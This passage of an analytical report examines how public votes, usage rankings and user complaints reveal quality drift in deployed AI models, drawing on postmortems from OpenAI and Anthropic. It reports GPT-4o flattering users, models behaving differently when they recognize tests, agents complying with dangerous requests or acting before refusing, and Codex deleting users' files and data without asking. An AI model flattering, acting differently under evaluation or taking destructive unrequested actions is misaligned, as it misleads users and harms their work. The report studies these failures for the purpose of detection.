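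$$z=\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B},\qquad P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens in an answer, and *γ* measures how much voters favor length. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a *z* of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, because readers notice the second difference far more. The calculation estimates *γ* and the models' strengths together, so a model no longer gets credit for wins due only to longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang treated headings, bold text and lists in the same way.

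Length mattered most, and formatting mattered much less. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Style control can also correct too much. A longer answer may be better because it works through the reasoning, and the method can't separate that from padding. A randomized trial could separate the two by showing visitors long and short versions of the same content, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said they hoped to run one. The effect of style also varies with the task. Arena noticed this on its search leaderboard and went back to uncorrected ratings there in August 2025. In May 2026 it reported two more biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. Voters favored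 the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

None of these corrections accounts for agreeableness. Suppose a visitor holds a mistaken belief, and one model politely corrects it while the other confirms it. The visitor may vote for the second without finding out which was right. If flattery raised a model's share of wins from 50% to 55%, its rating would rise by 35 points, more than the margin of error after 1,000 votes. Few people would be able to tell from the rating that flattery was the cause. OpenAI saw a similar effect outside Arena when its sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test before users objected to it.

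*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that voted leaderboards capture "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model ranked far above everything else but did worse in his own use, and when small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. Votes do carry some information about ability. Arena's visitors consistently preferred newer and more capable models in 2023 and 2024, and a programmer can often see at once which of two pieces of code works. Votes are much weaker evidence about qualities that a visitor can't check in a minute or two, such as factual accuracy in an unfamiliar field.

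Leaderboards built from votes and usage are weakest as evidence of good behavior. Someone who asks for help with a scam will presumably vote for the model that helps. Arena evidently recognizes the problem, because it didn't use votes for its first ranking of agent safety, published in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations. It had 15 open models attempt each request five times in an isolated environment, and other models judged whether the 15 had helped.

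On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, but the rate ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. A visitor who read only the final message would have seen a refusal and might well have approved. The test is limited because it relies on AI judges and nobody pressed the models further. Arena hasn't yet applied it to closed models such as GPT and Claude.

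Votes also influence the behavior they are supposed to measure. Arena shares conversations and votes with developers, and LMArena has told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". If voters prefer long or agreeable answers, the next generation of models can therefore learn to give them and earn higher ratings as a result. In July 2026, Arena used its *Product Changelog* to announce AutoEvals, a system that ranks models with reward models built on millions of past votes. It is presumably faster than waiting for people to vote, but it will also reproduce voters' biases.

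### Looking for drift in the votes

Votes have one advantage over complaints for detecting drift. Visitors compare two answers side by side, so rising expectations should affect both equally. Chen and colleagues found that choices between answers held steady in 2024 even as voters grew harsher.

Arena's published ratings are poor at detecting when a model gets worse, because Bradley-Terry treats a model's strength as constant and weights old and new votes equally. Suppose a model with 20,000 votes gets 50 points worse and now wins 43% of its battles against a model it used to beat half the time. After another 1,000 votes, its overall rating will have fallen by less than three points.

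A better method would compare the latest 1,000 votes with the earlier 20,000. The margin of error for the difference is about 22 points, so a fall of 50 would be clear, and the test would detect a fall of 32 about four times in five. Both periods would need the same opponents and similar prompts, because a change in prompts can move scores even if the models stay the same. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it warned that these chats contained longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, and that scores would shift slightly.

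Arena sometimes separates votes by date. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. The changelog includes no reason for this, but the cutoff would make sense if Anthropic was no longer serving the model that people had voted on earlier.

Even a perfect statistical alarm would cover only what Arena tests. Most entries are specific model versions, accessed through an API and often set to a high reasoning effort. For example, Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as added to the text leaderboard in November 2026 at the "Max" setting. Someone who uses an app's default effort gets different answers from the same weights. Arena also gives models its own instructions for some tasks. According to a copy that Willison published, Arena told models in its web development test to write a React component in TypeScript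 and avoid arbitrary style values, which no ordinary app would ask for.

The votes would therefore not have shown a fault confined to Claude Code or a lower default effort in a chat app. A few entries are closer to the product that customers use. Arena's coding leaderboard has listed several OpenAI models with the label "codex-harness", so votes on those could in principle reveal a bad update to the harness, but only if Arena kept installing the updates that customers get and compared votes from before and after each one.

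### Rankings by usage

OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens each one processes. Developers usually pay for those tokens and rely on the output in their projects, whereas voting on Arena is free. OpenRouter's ranking can therefore show, as Arena votes can't, which models developers choose when their own money and projects depend on the choice.

Tokens are a poor unit for counting people or tasks. Imagine that 10,000 people chat with Model A and use 2,000 tokens each per day, or 20 million in all. Fifty programmers each run an agent on Model B that uses 2 million tokens per day, or 100 million in all. Model B then has 83% of the tokens but 0.5% of the users. Agents use so many tokens partly because a harness typically resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step. A model that thinks at length also gets a larger share than one that does the same job with fewer tokens.

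Price distorts the shares further. If customers spend $1,000 on a model that charges $10 per million tokens and $1,000 on one that charges 50 cents, they get 100 million tokens from the first and 2 billion from the second, so the cheaper model has 95% of the tokens. Free offers remove the budget limit, so a model can climb the ranking during a promotion and drop far down it afterward, even if its quality never changes. Ranking models by what customers spend, with free use left out, would better show whether developers value them, although it would favor expensive models.

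A few large applications can also move the whole ranking. If one coding tool produces 30% of the traffic and changes its default from Model A to Model B, Model A's share may fall by up to 30 percentage points overnight. It will look as if thousands of programmers chose to switch models, when one company made the decision, perhaps to save money. Counting each application once would prevent this, but would give a weekend project the same weight as a major product.

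OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who goes directly to a provider, including people who use ChatGPT or Claude Code through a subscription. A model's share on OpenRouter could shrink because its customers started buying from the developer instead.

A falling share of usage is weak evidence of drift. Developers take time to leave, and they often leave because something better or cheaper has come out. A fault can also increase usage, since an agent that fails has to repeat its work. Vanik's use of Claude grew enormously in March 2026, the month when, by Vanik's account, Claude's work was at its worst. A more useful figure would be the proportion of applications using a model last week that still use it this week at the same price. A sudden fall in that figure, with no new rival on the market, would at least justify running some tests.

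Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens while people work with them, such as whether they download the finished file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals come from individual tasks, so they are more informative than token totals, but they depend heavily on how Arena defines them. One score originally measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and ignored sessions without failures, so agents got no credit for avoiding mistakes. In October 2026, Arena switched to counting failures per command, with an AI judge deciding what counted as a failure. Many models' scores shifted, and Arena promised to recalculate the old scores, which would otherwise not be comparable with the new ones.

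## What laboratories found when they investigated complaints

Voters, forum users and outside testers can judge a deployed model only by its output. The provider can also look up which server handled a request, which version of the product sent it, and what its engineers had changed that week. A company's published investigation is therefore the best check outsiders have on whether users' complaints were right, but it is imperfect because the company decides which complaints to investigate and how much to publish.

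### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, finishing the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hasn't published the share of answers that were sycophantic, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small share would have meant many answers.

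The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer by

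$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where *w* is the weight on the thumbs data. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from the thumbs data, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery. The order reverses when *w* passes one-third, so a moderate change in the mix can have a large effect on behavior. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and described the thumbs data only as a likely contributor. It also found cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that this happened broadly.

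OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve updates measured sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings.

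Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the good A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right to be uneasy in this case, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers had misgivings about most of them, this one correct warning would be much weaker evidence that their misgivings predict problems.

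### Claude's three bugs

In late summer 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) listed "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions, the works". On September 9, Anthropic confirmed two bugs and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Eight days later, it published a full account that included a third bug, which had affected Opus 4.1 for four days in August.

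The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer conversations. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the bug affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished applying the fix everywhere on September 18.

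About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A Vertex customer who told Claude Code users that Sonnet was working normally would almost certainly have been right about Vertex, at least as far as this bug went.

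The routing was also "sticky", so after one request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose a user sends 50 requests, in five sessions of ten, while 0.8% of traffic is being misrouted. If the system chose a server for each request, the user would have a 33% chance of reaching a wrong one at least once, and most affected users would have just one misrouted request. If it chose once per session, the chance would be only 4%, but an affected user would get ten misrouted requests in a row, so sticky routing produces fewer complaints but makes them more convincing.

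The other two bugs began on August 25, on servers that use Google's chips. One was a wrong setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, so an English answer could include Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. It affected Sonnet 4 until September 2. The third bug came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). According to Anthropic's incident notices, it also affected Opus 3 and some requests for Sonnet 4.

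Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. The company said this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If Claude writes a broken line of code and then fixes it, it still passes the benchmark, but the user has waited longer and used more of their allowance.

Problems that affect a small share of requests are also hard to detect with a benchmark. If Claude normally passes a benchmark 58% of the time, and 0.8% of its runs go to the wrong servers and all fail, the score falls by less than half a point. By the same formula as for MarginLab's tracker, detecting that fall would take about 178,000 runs in each period. If 16% of runs went to the wrong servers, about 450 runs in each period would be enough, but the share was that high only in the worst hour.

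Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore had trouble examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. A user who submitted a bad answer through the feedback button helped them more than someone who described the same answer on Reddit.

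Some outsiders thought Anthropic should have caught the bugs with simpler tests. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it releases changes, and that check might well have caught the second bug. Some of the frustration had other causes. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the service had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

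### Many small faults in Codex

OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex comes closest to a negative result among the published reports. Complaints had been increasing since around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reports that neither the company's own use of the product nor its main metrics immediately showed a problem. The company still assigned several engineers full time for a week to propose possible causes and test them one by one. They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

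OpenAI did find smaller problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and OpenAI removed it. More sessions were also using compaction, in which Codex summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary to free up space. Tests confirmed that Codex did worse the more often this happened in a session. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if it was interrupted halfway.

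A subtler bug affected constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug occasionally made the model switch languages mid-sentence. In OpenAI's example, an explanation of some code begins in English and ends in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected less than 0.25% of sessions. It gave no comparable figures for the other faults, and no start dates that would show how long they lasted.

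Users also complained that tasks took much longer than before. OpenAI's measurements showed that its servers' response times had improved. But in a few of the sessions users submitted, the model had been retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The complaints and the measurements could therefore both be right, because a task can take longer even on a faster server if the model spends several minutes waiting for a command to finish.

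The investigation relied on a new version of Codex's feedback command, which OpenAI released the day after announcing its plan. Engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Because OpenAI knows how much traffic each machine handles, it could compare each hardware type's share of reports with its share of traffic. Suppose one type of hardware handles 10% of sessions but accounts for 20 of a day's 100 reports. If that hardware were no worse than the rest, a count that high would occur by chance on only about one day in 500. A viral complaint would probably increase reports from every type of hardware by about the same proportion, so it wouldn't produce such a gap.

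OpenAI also trained statistical models to predict whether people would keep using Codex, based on their version, operating system, hardware and other details. The results gave some support to the suspicion about older machines. With so many details, a few are bound to correlate with people leaving by chance, so the separate hardware tests were important.

### A fault that survived the investigation

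One real fault remained in Codex after that week, in the part of the program that runs commands on the user's computer. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, John Zachary Fitch describes how he traced it as an outside developer in January 2026.

Programs inherit settings called environment variables from the terminal that starts them. Some of these settings specify where to find shared libraries, such as code for fast arithmetic or for using a graphics chip. A version of Codex released on October 1, 2025 deleted those settings at startup as a security measure. On computers that relied on them, programs run by Codex could no longer find the fast libraries and used slow ones without warning. Fitch measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it, and estimates slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics chips.

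Fitch found the cause by printing the settings in an ordinary terminal and again inside Codex, where they were missing. On January 8, Fitch posted the cause with instructions for reproducing the problem. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the release, and thanked Fitch in the release notes.

OpenAI's October tests had covered every version of Codex from 0.40 onward, including the first faulty one, 0.43, but didn't reveal the bug. Perhaps the test machines didn't need the deleted settings, or the tests checked whether the code was correct, not how fast it ran. Fitch's account is partly an advertisement to recruiters, and Fitch gives no evidence for the claim that the bug was the main obstacle to effective subagents. The bug itself is well established, because others could reproduce it and OpenAI fixed it. Nobody has published how many users it affected.

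### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API was unaffected. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

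The first was the lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic had introduced on March 4 because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume old sessions. The temporary copy that spares Claude from reprocessing a conversation expires when a user is away for a while, so Claude Code was supposed to remove Claude's old thinking once, after an idle hour. Instead, it kept removing all but the latest block of thinking at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users accurately described it as forgetful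 and repetitive.

Anthropic believes the same bug also caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner than expected. Removing thinking at every turn changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the temporary copy and Claude had to process more text again. Someone sorting complaints by subject would have put forgetfulness and usage limits in separate groups.

An experiment on another company's model suggests how much lost reasoning can matter. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on a set of puzzles, with a sixth of the output, when its harness kept earlier reasoning and used compaction. The experiment changed both settings together, and solving puzzles differs from editing software, so the result doesn't show how much lost reasoning hurt Claude Code.

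The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes helped hide it. One was an internal experiment, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking, happened to prevent the bug in most command-line sessions. If that was also true for customers, most people who used Claude Code in a terminal were unaffected, but Anthropic gives no share. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10, 15 days after introducing the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic asked it to review the original change with enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 wrongly flags sound code.

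The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic deleted the instruction on April 20.

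Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3%. Anyone who tries many lines on many tests will find some drops by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when the same drop appears in two models. Deleting the instruction was still sensible, because it was easy and the instruction might have been doing real harm.

Anthropic's account didn't satisfy everyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) quotes one reader who suspected that the March 26 change was meant to save money and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic's description mentions both speed and processing fewer tokens, so it may have had both motives. InfoQ also reports a complaint that Claude Code passes tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect. The postmortem didn't address this complaint. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses.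 In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the charge that it hadn't been open and pointed to the causes it had published.

### Deleted files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, the date of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Within two days, the AI commentator Matt Shumer wrote that the flagship version, Sol, had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Sol was running at its highest reasoning setting, according to 爱范儿's *Codex大改版口碑塌房，GPT-5.6成了Token刺客* (2026), a Chinese news report.

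By July 16, OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of such reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained the usual cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said the model tried to point HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the agent changes HOME in one command, the change doesn't carry over to the next, and the next command deletes the folder HOME refers to.

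Most cases occurred when users had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off both the sandbox, which restricts the files an agent can touch, and an automatic review of its actions. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include a date for a fix, the number of sessions in that mode or the results of any tests before the launch. Readers therefore can't calculate a failure rate, but OpenAI didn't need one to find the cause. It is also much easier to establish whether a folder is gone than whether a model has become less intelligent.

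### What the cases have in common

The table lists each fault separately where a report covers more than one.

| Case | Complaint | Cause | Share affected | From change to fix | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | Combined training changes, probably including thumbs data | Everyone on the update; share of answers not given | About 5 days | Evaluations and A/B test looked good; some testers uneasy |
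| Claude, Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Worse coding, lost context | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days; 44 on all platforms | Evaluations missed it |
| Claude, Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Stray characters, broken code | Wrong server setting | Not given | 8 days | Evaluations missed it |
| Claude, Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Weaker answers | Compiler fault | Not given | Almost 2 weeks | Evaluations missed it |
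| Codex, Oct. 2025 | General decline, slow tasks | Several small faults | Under 0.25% of sessions for language switching; others not given | Not given | No early sign; later tests confirmed some faults |
| Codex, Oct. 2025–Jan. 2026 | Slow commands | Deleted environment variables | Not given | 100 days | Tests of the faulty version missed it |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Seemed less intelligent | Lower default effort | Most users kept the default | 34 days | Slight loss, accepted in advance |
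| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition | Discarded reasoning | Some sessions idle for over an hour; share not given | 15 days | Reviews and tests missed it |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Worse code | Brevity instruction | Not given | 4 days | No loss at first; 3% on a later test |
| Codex, July 2026 | Deleted files | Mistake with HOME | A handful of reports | Explained after 7 days; fix date not given | Not given |

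Faults that affected only some requests or computers took the longest to repair. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing and OpenAI took 100 days to restore the environment variables, whereas the GPT-4o update, which reached everyone at once, lasted about five days. The lower effort setting also lasted a long time, because Anthropic, which already knew the cause, needed to be persuaded that users disliked the trade-off.

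Internal tests failed in several ways. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's benchmarks gave Claude full credit when it corrected its own mistakes. In spring 2026, many Anthropic employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Both companies responded to such gaps by moving more employees to the public version, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026.

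### Noticing a fault and diagnosing it

In these cases, users were often right that something had changed, and they sometimes described the symptoms very well, though they were often wrong about the cause. People familiar with a product can notice that it is behaving differently, but diagnosing the fault requires changing one layer at a time to see which change makes the problem disappear.

None of the published investigations confirms users' favorite explanation, that the provider was secretly weakening the model to save money, although Anthropic's lower effort setting was a deliberate trade-off. The three changes that affected Claude were all in the product around the model, not in the weights, which some users suspected Anthropic had replaced or compressed in March 2026. For users who found Codex slow in October 2025, the cause was missing settings on their own computers, though they would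 naturally have blamed the model or OpenAI's servers.

Outsiders can make correct diagnoses if they can inspect the layer at fault. Fitch could do so because Codex runs on the user's computer and its code is public, but nobody outside Anthropic could have inspected its routing. In July 2026, developers found a public code change that cut the amount of text Codex could work with at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. According to *OpenAI's Codex context cut puts enterprise AI coding workflows on notice*, some worried that Codex would now compact sessions sooner. If summaries took up no space, a million-token session would need three compactions instead of two. The code confirmed the change, but its effect on people's work was still open to dispute, and OpenAI hadn't explained why it made the cut.

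A log can show which model produced a reply without showing why that model was used. In February 2026, a subscriber noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging, and a log excerpt in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* shows that GPT-5.2 had produced the reply. One paying customer called such rerouting theft. A mistake in OpenAI's screening for hacking had apparently flagged ordinary users as suspicious. The subscriber had correctly noticed the change and identified the model, but the log contained nothing about the screening.

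Companies misdiagnose faults too. OpenAI's engineers spent a week investigating Codex without finding the deleted settings, and Anthropic's first notice in September 2025 covered only two of the three bugs.

Even a confirmed fault doesn't vindicate everyone who complained while it lasted. Let *s* be the share of requests that a fault affects, *f* the normal failure rate and *f′* the failure rate for affected requests. The share of all failures that the fault causes is

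$$\frac{s(f'-f)}{f+s(f'-f)}$$

If Sonnet 4 normally failed 5% of the time and going to the wrong server doubled this to 10%, the bug would have caused less than 1% of the failures users saw when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 14% in the worst hour. If every misrouted request had failed, the figures would have been 13% and 75%. I Like Kill Nerds took Anthropic's notice as proof that users hadn't imagined the decline. This was fair for users in general, but under the milder assumption, most August complaints about a particular bad answer would have been about ordinary failures. The same caution applies to Vanik's logs, in which the decline began before any of the three changes that Anthropic confirmed.

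### Why these cases don't give an accuracy rate

All of these investigations found at least one real fault, but we can't infer from them how often waves of complaints are justified, because a company has little reason to write a long report about complaints that turned out to be unfounded. If users produced 100 waves of complaints and companies published ten reports, all about real faults, those reports would look the same whether 20 or 90 of the waves came from real faults.

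Laboratories can also fix real faults without fully reporting them. In May 2026, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI didn't say what the issues were and published no postmortem (Editor J, 2026, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*). The complaints at the time were probably justified, but outsiders can't tell how many users the issues affected or whether the issues explain most of the complaints.

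Finding a fault doesn't prove that it caused the complaints, either. Providers change their products constantly, so a careful search will nearly always find one. During the October investigation, OpenAI's engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface that Codex uses and found that the interface had been adding two unnecessary line breaks to each request. They tested the effect and concluded that it made no difference. A less careful team might have blamed the line breaks, and users would have taken that as confirmation of their complaints.

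Complaints can also continue after a repair. Editor J cites users who still called Opus 4.7 nerfed in May, three weeks after Anthropic deleted the brevity instruction. InfoQ mentions a user who reported that similar wording was still in the system prompt, and treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence without a comparison on the same tasks. The remaining complaints may reflect another fault, or users' expectations after weeks of bad news.

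Providers also investigate themselves. They choose which records to examine, and they would rather report a bug than a decision to cut quality. Their reports still deserve considerable trust on technical points, particularly when the findings are embarrassing, as when OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Outsiders have confirmed a few details because parts of the software are public, but they can't check a company's claims about its motives or the share of its traffic that a fault affected.

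To measure how often complaints point to a real fault, researchers would have to list complaint waves before anyone knew the results and investigate every one. That rate still wouldn't measure how often a real fault leads to complaints, which would require a list of faults that includes the ones nobody noticed.

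## Whether laboratories and evaluators should use these signals

Nobody has measured how often a wave of complaints points to a real fault, so laboratories and independent evaluators have to decide how to use complaints without knowing this. How reliable a signal needs to be depends on its use. An unnecessary investigation takes some engineers a few days, whereas a badly chosen training reward can change how a model treats millions of people. The case for using public signals is therefore strong for prompting an investigation or suggesting a new test, weaker for deciding on a release or rollback, and weakest for training the model.

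### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose that 10% of weeks contain a real fault, and that a tracker raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, which combines how common faults are with how reliable the alarm is, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.2}=\frac{0.08}{0.26}\approx 0.31$$

Over a year the tracker would raise 13 or 14 alarms, of which about four would be correct. A week without an alarm is more informative, because it has only a 2.7% chance of containing a fault. These results depend heavily on how common faults are. If only 2% of weeks contained one, fewer than 8% of the same tracker's alarms would be correct.

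An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by four (0.8/0.2), from 1:9 to 4:9. A second alarm of the same quality from an independent source multiplies them by four again, to 16:9, which is a probability of 64%.

Trackers and complaint threads are seldom independent. People read about a falling score and then post that they noticed it too, and developers build trackers because a forum is already full of complaints. Two trackers that use the same benchmark share its broken tasks, so one harmless change in how a model interprets an ambiguous instruction can trigger both. Suppose that after a tracker raises an alarm, a complaint thread becomes popular in 90% of weeks with a real fault and, because users have seen the alarm, in 60% of weeks without one. The thread then multiplies the odds of a real fault by only 1.5, raising the probability from 31% to 40%.

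### Investigations and new tests

Users' reactions can show a laboratory where to look for problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The differences this search found between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also matched what people had written on social media, for instance that GPT-5 seemed less warm.

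Some faults are hard to recognize without the user's reaction. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and came back annoyed.

A doubling is still only modest evidence. Sheahan gives no base rate, but if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, 98 of every 100 souring ones would contain none. The signal can help a laboratory choose which conversations to examine, but it is far too weak to show that the model is at fault. The main argument against investigating is that false alarms waste time. A laboratory would soon stop responding if every alarm took several engineers a week, as the Codex investigation did, but it can tolerate nine false alarms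 a year if the first step is to rerun a prompt twenty times.

The argument for turning complaints into tests comes from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which points out that tests before release cover only the problems somebody has thought to look for. Complaints suggest other problems to test for. After the GPT-4o rollback, for example, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

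OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes two weaknesses of tests built around known failures. These tests favor situations in which the failure has already occurred, so they can be a poor guide to how common it is in ordinary use. Models can also recognize many of these tests and may behave differently in them. If a prompt is famous, later models may also have seen the answer. These are good reasons to use a complaint only to identify a behavior, and to write new tasks that test for it, including some where the behavior would be correct. For example, a test inspired by "You're absolutely right" needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

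### Releases and rollbacks

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best argument for letting impressions stop a launch. The company later promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early in an optional "alpha" phase.

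That promise covers the judgments of experienced testers who have spent a long time with a model, so it doesn't mean a laboratory should withdraw a model because of a forum thread. Favorable public signals should influence a launch even less, since OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o partly because users rated it well.

Whether to roll back on an uncertain alarm depends on the costs of being wrong. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, *L* the harm from leaving it in place and *C* the cost of a needless rollback, rolling back is better when

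$$\frac{L}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The harm has to be at least 2.25 times the cost at a probability of 31%, but only a little over half the cost at 64%. One credible report of deleted files could therefore justify switching off a feature at once, while several alarms about a wordy model might justify only a closer look. A provider can reduce *C* by releasing updates to a small share of users first, so a rollback disturbs fewer people.

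### Training on users' reactions

OpenAI says user ratings are often a useful training signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings also come from real use, in far greater numbers than a laboratory could collect by paying people to judge answers. But OpenAI believes that training on them probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

Sheahan uses users' moods only to find conversations worth examining, not as a target for the model to optimize, so the moods remain useful as a warning. A model rewarded for keeping people cheerful could learn to soothe users after deleting rows of their data. It would keep deleting rows, but nobody could find the problem by looking for unhappy users. Training on public votes or complaints would also let rivals and pranksters influence the model directly.

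When users find a fault, a laboratory can train the model to avoid it without training on the users' reactions. For the Excel macro, it could reward the model for asking which cells to delete, and use human reviewers or automatic tests to judge the result. It could then still use the rate of complaints about deleted data as a separate check on whether the training had worked.

### Other evidence to combine with public signals

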